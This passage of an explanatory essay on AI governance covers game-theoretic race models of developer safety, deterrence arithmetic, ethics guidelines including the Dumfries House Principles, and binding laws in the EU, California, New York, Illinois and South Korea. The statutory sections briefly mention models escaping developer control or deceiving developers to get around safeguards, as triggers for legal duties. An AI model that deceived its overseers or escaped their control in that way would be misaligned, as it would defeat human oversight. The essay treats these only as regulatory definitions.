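A developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. But each gets 0.3 when both are unsafe and would get 0.5 if both were safe, so a rule that made both safe would benefit both.

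This holds only for a certain range of risk. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is now the unsafe speed. At a speed of 1.5, that threshold is 33%. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% at the same speed. Between 33% and 78%, developers come to behave unsafely, which leaves them all worse off, and regulation helps. Above 78%, they become safe without it. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm, because it slows down a race in which taking risks is beneficial on average. With more competitors, regulation helps over a wider range of risk, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

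Safe behaviour also spreads more easily when the race is long. Income along the way then counts for more than the distant prize, and a developer loses some of that income if others catch it being unsafe. Han and colleagues even find cases in which a regulator should encourage more risk-taking.

The claim that regulation does harm when the risk is below 33% needs a large qualification, because it counts only what the developers earn. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each, compared with 0.5 for two safe ones. If their failures also harm outsiders by more than 0.1 per developer on average, unsafe development is worse overall. Preventing harm to outsiders is the whole reason for a law that protects people from losing their savings to voice-cloning scams. The low-risk result is therefore a good argument against regulating an experimental product that can hurt only its maker, but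 a poor one against rules on frontier models.

### Promises with a sanction attached

A regulator who doesn't know the risk can't tell which of these ranges a race is in. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it makes blanket penalties hard to target. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can slow down unsafe ones, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but lose some speed themselves. Such punishment can make safety the better strategy when the risk is moderate, but it suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewarding safe developers, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids this problem in several of the scenarios.

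*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes letting two developers agree, before they race, to act safely. The agreement stands only if both sign. If a signatory then breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it. A developer that declines to sign may take risks without punishment.

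When risk is low, most developers in the simulations decline to sign and innovate freely. When it is moderate, the successful strategy is to sign, keep the promise and punish partners who don't. When it is high, developers act safely even without signing. The arrangement therefore gives roughly the right result at each level of risk, without anyone having to measure the risk first. Blanket punishment gives the wrong result at low risk when it is severe and burdens the punisher little, and it leaves much unsafe behaviour at moderate risk when it is weak.

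These results don't support ordinary company pledges, because the commitments in the simulations are voluntary to make but punished if broken. When punishment is weak, some participants promise safety and then cheat. At moderate risk, refusing to sign brings no advantage because signatories who meet a non-signatory drop their own precautions too. In the real world, this would mean careful companies threatening to become careless. A government could replace that threat with another penalty for not signing, such as exclusion from public contracts, but the arrangement would then be less voluntary.

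### When a penalty deters

The arithmetic of deterrence is short. A breach does not pay when

q × F > G,

where G is the gain from the breach, F is the penalty and q is the chance that the company ends up paying it.

Suppose that skipping a safety step gains a company $100 million. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the company is $99 million ahead even if it is certain to be fined. Better inspection therefore can't make the penalty a deterrent unless the law counts more than a hundred separate breaches. Now suppose the fine is 3% of turnover and the company turns over $20 billion. The fine is $600 million, so the breach stops being profitable once q, the chance of being fined, exceeds 100/600, or one in six. The first penalty resembles the ceiling in California's law, and the second resembles the ceiling in the European Union's.

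A q of one in six can be hard to reach because somebody has to notice the breach, the regulator has to prove it, and the fine has to survive an appeal. If each of these happens half the time, q is only one in eight. The expected fine is then $75 million, and skipping the step is still profitable.

A fine is rarely the only cost of a breach. The next table adds other costs, using invented numbers and assuming a 10% chance that the breach comes to light and has consequences.

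| Cost of the breach | Size if it happens | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $600 million | 10% | $60 million |
| Customers who leave | $150 million | 10% | $15 million |
| Damages to victims | $2,000 million | 1% | $20 million |
| A month's ban from the market | $500 million in lost profit | 10% | $50 million |

The chance for damages is lower because an accident has to happen and the victims have to prove what caused it. The fine, the lost customers and the damages add up to $95 million, just short of the gain. The threat of a ban raises the total to $145 million, so the breach is no longer profitable. For a large company, a month without sales can cost nearly as much as a fine of 3% of its yearly turnover, and that loss has no cap.

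Loss of reputation is the least dependable of these penalties. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses another evolutionary model, in which developers lose users' trust when the press covers their misconduct. Coverage can make safe development spread, but it fails if the reporting is unreliable, if users find it too burdensome to follow, or if safety is too expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes the harsher assumption that an unsafe developer earns nothing from its product if it is found out, which describes a market ban better than bad publicity. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, still lists the effect of scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

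Costs may also fall on the wrong company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers businesses, such as travel agencies, that build chatbots on another firm's model. It assumes that these businesses, not the model's developer, bear the reputational losses and penalties, because responsibility is hard to assign. If that is right, a large fine on such a business gives the developer a reason to invest in safety only to the extent that the business will pay more for a safer model.

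The harder problem is that G grows with the prize, so a penalty much larger than the cost of a skipped test can still be too small to deter a lab from skipping it. In the two-team race above, the first cut of 0.01 in safety gained the team 0.005 of the prize after allowing for the extra risk, or $500 million if the prize is worth $100 billion. A $600 million fine would then deter the cut only if the chance of paying it exceeded five in six. Binding rivals to the same rule doesn't remove the temptation because, as Gan notes, a lab that cheats in secret still improves its odds.

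Tan thinks liability can deter developers from risking a catastrophe, even though nobody may be left to sue. Liability falls only on the developer that deploys, while the catastrophe harms both, so liability doesn't cancel out of the comparison. It closes the suicide region between two rivals if it reaches twice the cost that the catastrophe imposes on each. Tan adds that the flaws behind an extinction would also cause smaller disasters, for which courts could still award damages. This helps somewhat, but no company has enough assets to cover the liability required. A penalty for skipping the precaution, payable whether or not anything goes wrong, looks more practical. Tan also proposes making the developers share the prize, which lowers G directly.

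### Do people behave like this?

Nobody has tested these models on AI companies, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played a version of the race. They played in pairs, each as a company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who got further won a prize, but a winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything. For a player who was unsafe in every round, the chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

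The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. This fits poorly with the deterrence condition, because in a simplified version of the game the best strategy is to start unsafe at 60% and safe at 90%. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

When a player had just been safe and the race was level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe than if the rival had been safe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these analyses beforehand, and the results show association rather than cause. They fit the idea that people cut safety because they see others doing it. If so, a regulator might gain more by letting each company see that its rivals are complying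 than by raising a fine that is already large.

A company with lawyers, investors and years to plan may calculate the expected fine more carefully than a volunteer playing about nine rounds of an online game for a small payment. It can also respond in ways that none of the models include, such as lobbying to change the rule or moving the work abroad. All the models also treat a developer as a single decision-maker who knows G and q. In a real company, a manager who skips a test to meet a launch date may get a bonus, while the shareholders pay the fine years later.

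## What ethical guidelines say

In the race models, a developer is either safe or unsafe, and everyone agrees which is which. Real developers have no agreed definition of safe development. Ethical guidelines are usually the first attempt to write one, and companies, governments and charities have published hundreds of them, mostly since 2016.

### Counting the principles

Researchers compare guidelines by coding them, which means reading each text and marking the values it contains. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded 84 texts and grouped related words under eleven principles. For example, they counted "safety", "harm" and "precaution" as non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm. No principle appeared in every text. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, while solidarity appeared in only 6.

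*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorts 47 principles from 36 prominent texts into eight themes. It counts a text towards a theme if the text contains any of that theme's principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) covers 21 major guidelines (22 in the 2020 journal version) and applies a stricter test. Except in very short texts, an issue counts only if the text gives it at least a paragraph. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) identifies 17 principles in 200 texts.

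| Share of texts that include | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 71% | 83% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 81% | 76% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 81% | 67% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 71% | 78% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 81% | 69% |

All four studies found these values in most of their texts. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the samples overlap. Google's principles and the Montréal Declaration, for example, appear in several of them. The share of texts that include privacy ranges from 56% to 97%, probably more because each team chose and coded its texts differently than because people's values changed.

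A tick in such a table also does not show how much a text contains. Hagendorff gave six ticks to Microsoft's guideline, which was 75 words long, and eighteen to one by the engineers' association IEEE, which was more than 108,000 words long.

People who write guidelines may use the same word but want different things. Jobin and colleagues found that calls for transparency included demands to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, and who had invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. This difference matters to anyone drafting a law, because technical solutions leave the company in charge, without the outside scrutiny an audit brings.

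Of the four studies, only Corrêa and colleagues sorted their texts by legal force. About 98% of the texts contained provisions that impose no legal obligation, and 4.5% contained something stricter (some contained both). Even among texts from governments, which can make law, only about 19% contained something stricter. These shares are low partly because a search for guidelines finds few statutes. None of the studies counted how many texts named someone to enforce them.

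Coding also shows what the guidelines leave out. Only two of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines discussed protection for whistleblowers, and four discussed certifying AI products. He also reports that none discussed existential threats or machine consciousness. The claim about existential threats looks mistaken, because his sample includes the Asilomar Principles of 2017, which include a principle on planning for "catastrophic or existential risks", and OpenAI's charter, which is largely about the safe development of highly capable AI. He was still right that the subject was rare.

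These methods can show what authors were willing to publish and roughly who they were. For example, Jobin and colleagues found no guideline issued by an African or South American country on its own. But reading guidelines can't show whether programmers behaved differently afterwards. Hagendorff asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers "No, most often not". He may be right, but his table can't show that. Testing it takes an experiment, such as asking programmers to decide cases with and without a professional code in front of them.

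Almost all countries and organisations endorse some form of AI principles, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds broad consensus on values, but persistent trouble in applying them. The available toolkits are often too general for a particular industry's rules, and they call for complex, expensive audits.

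### The OECD, UNESCO and Metzinger's charter

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. They cover well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, and more than forty countries now adhere to them. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This provision has a similar purpose to the freeze law, but it applies only "as appropriate", and each government decides what is appropriate.

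In November 2021, 193 states adopted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It opposes the use of AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) and for mass surveillance, and it asks states not to give AI systems legal personality. States are supposed to report on their progress, but a state that reports no progress faces no penalty.

In *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2018), written for the European Parliament's research service, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for worldwide safety standards for AI research. He argued that they would work only if they bound every country doing the research, because otherwise the work would move to wherever safety rules were weakest. The race models give this some support, since in them a common rule reduces the danger far more than one lab's restraint does.

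Metzinger also proposed that the European Union ban research that aims at artificial consciousness or risks creating it, mainly to avoid creating beings that suffer. This proposal is separable from the safety standards, since a country could sign up to those while believing that no machine will ever feel anything.

No such charter exists, probably because states are less willing to agree to a text that binds them. UNESCO could get 193 states to agree on its text partly because it bound none of them.

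### The Dumfries House Principles

The largest AI companies helped write a new guideline in the autumn of 2026. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland that September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, then developed a text with them in confidential discussions and published it on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists contributors from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and charities. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell who proposed or weakened a given sentence.

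Reports conflict on whether any companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, describes a five-page document with no list of signatories, and the foundation's announcement doesn't list any either. The companies most likely welcomed the text without signing it.

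Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) prints the ten headings. In short form, with some details from Faisal, they are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power carries responsibility, and no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI.
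5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human.
6. The principles apply to the physical world too, including robots and self-driving cars.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. People should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly, including its use of energy, water and land.
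9. AI should create fulfilling work, and the entry-level jobs on which young people start need protection.
10. AI should widen access to education, especially for poorer young people.

Most of this would have fitted easily into the samples of 2019, though privacy is missing from the ten headings. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), the text also includes a request that developers address "potential existential risks", which few of the early guidelines mentioned.

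None of the principles depends on whether AI is conscious, though Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said when he welcomed them that AI should be a tool and not an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". The Ditchley Foundation, however, lists AI's "ultimate form" among the questions the principles cannot resolve.

The ninth principle addresses a harm that builds up from many lawful uses of AI, in which thousands of firms may each hire one fewer trainee because software does the work. The list has no separate heading for deliberate misuse by criminals, but this may not matter much because criminals are unlikely to consult ethical guidelines.

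### Turning a principle into a requirement

The fifth principle is the most specific, so it is the fairest to check against the five parts of an enforceable safety requirement: who, what, test, checker and consequence. It supplies only part of the "what". Faisal reports no enforcement mechanism, and Thesis9 reports no penalties and no body that checks on the companies.

A hospital could comply with a requirement for human review by paying someone to approve four hundred decisions a day without checking them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Crick adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that the reviewer needs permission to overrule the system and enough time to do it.

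The table applies this to one of the four decisions, denying care. The checkable version is invented.

| Part | The published principle | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | No one in particular | Any health insurer that uses AI to recommend refusing treatment |
| What | A human decides | No refusal takes effect until a doctor with authority to overrule the system has read the patient's file; the patient can appeal to a second doctor |
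| Test | None | Each year the doctors receive 200 invented files in which the system wrongly recommends refusal, and must overrule at least 180 |
| Checker | None | Inspectors from the health regulator, who write the files and mix them in with real ones |
| Consequence | None | The insurer stops using the system until its doctors pass, and pays a fine for every refusal that no doctor reviewed |

The test separates good review from bad quite well. Doctors who catch 95% of wrong recommendations would fail it about once in a thousand attempts, and doctors who catch 80% would pass even less often than that. A doctor could pass by overruling every refusal, but an insurer has its own reasons to discourage this.

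The rule would still leave a good deal of harm. If the system wrongly recommended refusing treatment to 10,000 patients a year and doctors caught 90% of the errors, 1,000 patients would go without treatment unless they appealed. The rule also covers only care. Convictions, imprisonment and killing would each need a separate test, and an inspector probably could not add invented targets to a real battle.

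Drafting also reveals disagreements among people who support the same principle. An insurer and a patient could both support the fifth principle but disagree about whether software that moves the patient to the back of a nine-month waiting list has denied care.

It also isn't clear who would do the checking in Britain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI but no single body co-ordinates them. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The version above has this flaw because it puts every duty on the insurer and none on the company that built the software.

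### Are principles useless?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compares AI development with medicine, where a short list of principles has had real influence. He argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and owe the patient a duty, whereas a developer also answers to an employer and its investors. Over a long professional history, doctors have settled much of what good practice means. Hospitals have proven ways, such as ethics committees, of turning principles into daily decisions. Doctors who behave badly enough can lose the right to practise.

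Mittelstadt thinks agreement on principles may only postpone the argument. People who all endorse "fairness" can hold incompatible views of it, and the conflict appears when somebody has to build something, as in the small example of the waiting list.

"Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI", the title of Mittelstadt's paper, is a weak claim, since principles don't guarantee good conduct in medicine either. But his comparison with medicine is useful because it shows what AI development lacks. A legislature could supply some of this, and Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. A shared aim, which medicine has, would be much harder to legislate for while AI companies are racing each other.

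Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) goes further, arguing that the principles are meaningless, because their terms are vague and contested; isolated, because the industry and the universities that train its staff largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to those who break them. Munn also argues that a worse problem is that they take up money and effort that could have gone into something effective. Hagendorff had made the related charge that companies publish guidelines partly to persuade legislators that no law is necessary.

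Munn's complaints that principles are meaningless and that they are toothless can't both apply to the same principle, because companies can't break a principle that is too vague to be broken. They can apply to different principles, and the Dumfries text has examples of each. It is hard to see what would violate "AI is an essential engine of human progress", but a machine that convicted people by itself would plainly violate the fifth principle. The charge of wasted effort is harder to assess, because nobody knows what the people who wrote the guidelines would otherwise have done. Some of them might have drafted laws, but a company's public relations staff probably would not have.

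Defenders of principles can reply that principles are modestly useful because they give people from different countries and professions a common vocabulary and give critics something to cite. Thesis9 points out that if a company that welcomed the Dumfries principles later removes every route of appeal to a human, the gap between its words and its conduct will be easier to show. How much that achieves depends on whether the company cares about the criticism. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Reporters could quote the deleted words, but nobody could make the company restore them.

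The best argument for guidelines is that legislators sometimes turn them into law. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of experts, who published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* the following April. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* lists the guidelines' seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, and notes that the AI Act refers to the guidelines. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said that its minimum requirements came from the experts' guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Human oversight began as a heading with some questions for companies to ask themselves, but the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. A company that breaches this duty risks a fine.

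The guidelines also recommended attention to society and the environment, but the Act mostly leaves that to voluntary codes.

This case shows that guidelines can be useful, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. The body that commissioned the guidelines also had the power to propose laws, and it might have written similar rules without them. No legislature commissioned the Dumfries principles. A route into law is conceivable, though, because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the reception for them and wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit that Britain will host in 2027.

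The European experts' work also shows how companies can shape a text before it becomes law. Metzinger, one of the experts, had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In an April 2019 newspaper article, he described how members from industry pressed the group to drop the phrase, which the final version replaced with "critical concerns". He called the result ethics washing. His examples of red lines included social scoring and weapons that select and kill people on their own. Five years later the AI Act banned social scoring, but it does not apply to military systems.

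## What binding rules require

The European Union's AI Act now bans ten practices, including social scoring. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act with the guidelines and recommendations that most governments were issuing when the EU adopted it in 2024. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have since passed laws of their own. Whether these laws cover a company depends on what people use its system for, how much computing went into training the model, or how much money the company earns, and never on whether the system is conscious.

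### Banned and high-risk uses in the European Union

Eight of the ten bans have applied since February 2025. Besides social scoring, they cover AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, AI that exploits their age, disability or poverty, and predictions based only on profiling that someone will commit a crime. They also cover scraping the internet to build face databases, reading emotions at work or in school, inferring traits such as religion from a person's face or body, and most live face recognition by police in public places. Several have exceptions; for example, an employer may use AI to read emotions for safety reasons.

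The other two bans come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says they start on 2 December 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording, which sets different rules for sellers and users. A company may not sell a system meant to produce such material. It also may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it without much technical modification, unless that system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system to produce such material.

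Sellers must make their systems safe and cannot meet this duty by publishing a document, but the test for safety is loose. According to the amending law's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If people made ten million attempts and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, the system would still produce 10,000 abusive images, and it is unclear whether that filter would be adequate. A company that breaks any of the ten bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

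High-risk systems are legal but carry duties. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone high-risk uses. AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products, so no company has to meet them yet.

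Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that supplies such a system must look for foreseeable risks and reduce them, use suitable training data, keep technical records and automatic logs, and explain the system's limits to its customers. The system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and a person must be able to oversee it. An employer or bank that uses the system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. For most stand-alone systems, the supplier checks its own compliance before selling them.

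The Act does not give a figure for how accurate recruitment software has to be. European standards bodies are writing the details, and a company that follows a published standard will be presumed to have met the matching duty. The legislature has therefore left much of the decision about what counts as safe enough to technical committees.

The list identifies high-risk AI by its use, so it can miss a dangerous product. An office agent is not high-risk just because it can delete a company's database. Software that recommends refusing treatment may also fall outside the list. The list includes setting health insurance prices and deciding who qualifies for public healthcare, but it doesn't clearly include a private insurer's decision to reject a claim.

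### Europe's rules for the most capable models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, has no single use to list, so the Act regulates the model itself. Since August 2025, every company that offers a new one in the EU has had to document it, give information about it to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on the developer of a model capable enough to cause large-scale harm, which it calls "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), and assess and reduce these risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

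"Assess and reduce" is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice and published it in July 2025. The safety chapter names four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Developers decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and may not release a model that exceeds that level. They must normally bring in outside evaluators too, and they report their findings to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

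Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this by other means. The code's weak point is that each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge that level.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. New York and California give their regulators no comparable power to test a model or order it off the market.

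### Counting the computing

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The American state laws use 10^26. A common approximation gives the total for a given model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

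A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train. This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The table compares it with other hypothetical models.

| Model | Operations | Over 10^25 (EU)? | Over 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
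| The same model, then 9 × 10^25 operations of further training | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |

The third model has five times as many parameters as the first but uses only a quarter as much computing, because most of its parameters aren't used for any given token. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more computing for each answer. That computing happens after training, so it doesn't count towards California's threshold.

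The European threshold is more flexible. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it, for example because very many businesses use it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. In California, a state department must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

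### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. According to Davis Polk (2026), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both laws cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

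A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. New York requires the framework to describe these things "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

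Both laws also require a large developer to follow its own framework, which makes its voluntary commitments legally binding. For example, if a company commits to having outside testers check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, skipping the check is illegal. A company that commits only to considering outside testing can still decide against it after considering it. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise little, and New York's "in detail" requirement only partly addresses this.

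Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify* on much the same grounds as Amodei gives for starting with disclosure. Under it, the state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to choose their own precautions, and checks what they disclose. SB 53 provides for the trust more than the checking, because the state receives summaries that the companies have written and the law creates no right to examine a model.

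The laws deal only with "catastrophic" risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or "would constitute" murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

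The comparison with a human only partly avoids the question of whether a model has a mind. Whether an act is murder or theft depends on what the culprit intended, and the laws don't specify how to apply that test to software. A court would probably have to infer the model's purpose from its behaviour, much as juries do with people.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

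The definition of an incident is narrow. If a thief copies a frontier model, its developer has to report this only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, its developer has to report this only if the damage is catastrophic or the model also deceived the developer to get round its controls. The deception must have clearly increased the risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The reports are confidential, and the public gets only a yearly summary that names no one.

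SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues, but not when they report to journalists or outside testing organisations. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection.

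California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements. A start-up that spent $1 billion of investors' money on a frontier model but earned $50 million a year would be bound by these duties but could not be fined for breaking them, so the duties would lack what Crawford and Ostrom's grammar calls an "or else".

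New York also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so although the requirement resembles a licence, it does not depend on whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois went further in July 2026, enacting the first American state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether its models are safe. The audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

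### California's two laws on auditors

California's governor signed two laws on outside auditors on 9 September 2026, and reports from that October of such a law may refer to either. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the better-known one. It requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. A company may pay such an auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

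SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier draft would have created a state AI safety commission, which some summaries of the law still mention. BSA, a software industry group, reports that amendments in August removed the commission and the plans for minimum safety standards. An audit can still help a company in court as relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case.

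The other statute, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not audit a company in which they have a financial interest, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the company for a year after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to be lenient.

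California will therefore regulate AI auditors without making frontier developers hire them. Illinois will make developers hire them.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a single statute that covers much of what American state laws leave out. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Suppliers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, explain its results where technically possible and keep a person in charge. Developers of the largest systems, which a decree defines partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the science ministry. Unlike the EU, South Korea has no list of banned uses.

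The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The Korean fine applies to a company that fails to notify users, fails to appoint a required local representative or disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct a breach. A developer that neglects the risks of a large system is therefore fined only if it also disobeys such an order. The order may matter more than the fine, since few large companies would want to defy a ministry openly.

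### Disclosing and being safe

The table describes the rules under the five parts of an enforceable safety requirement. It divides one part, the "what", into duties to disclose and duties to be safe.

| | EU: banned uses | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable models | California and New York | South Korea: largest systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
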